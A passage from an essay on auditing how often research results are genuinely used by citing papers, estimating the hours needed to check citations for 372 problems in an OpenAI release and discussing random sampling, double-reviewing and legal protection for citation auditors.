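The main drawback is the time required. At 20 minutes a paper, checking 100 citations takes about 33 hours. Doing this for all 372 problems in OpenAI's release would take about 12,400 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work, assuming each problem eventually had that many citations. Checking a sample of 20 per problem would take a little over a year, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a result that most citing papers needed from one that almost none did.

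The sample has to be random, so it can't be a list of uses chosen by the producer. Two auditors should separately judge some of the same papers, since reviewers who work from opinion often disagree. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) outlines ways for journals, reviewers and readers to recognise formulaic papers, and auditors could use the same methods.

Manual checking can catch manipulation. Retraction Watch reports that an international computing society began to retract conference papers for "citation falsification" after an outsider flagged them. The retractions began months after a court had convicted that person of defamation. Professional citation auditors would need legal protection as well as a salary, particularly if they examine a large company's results.
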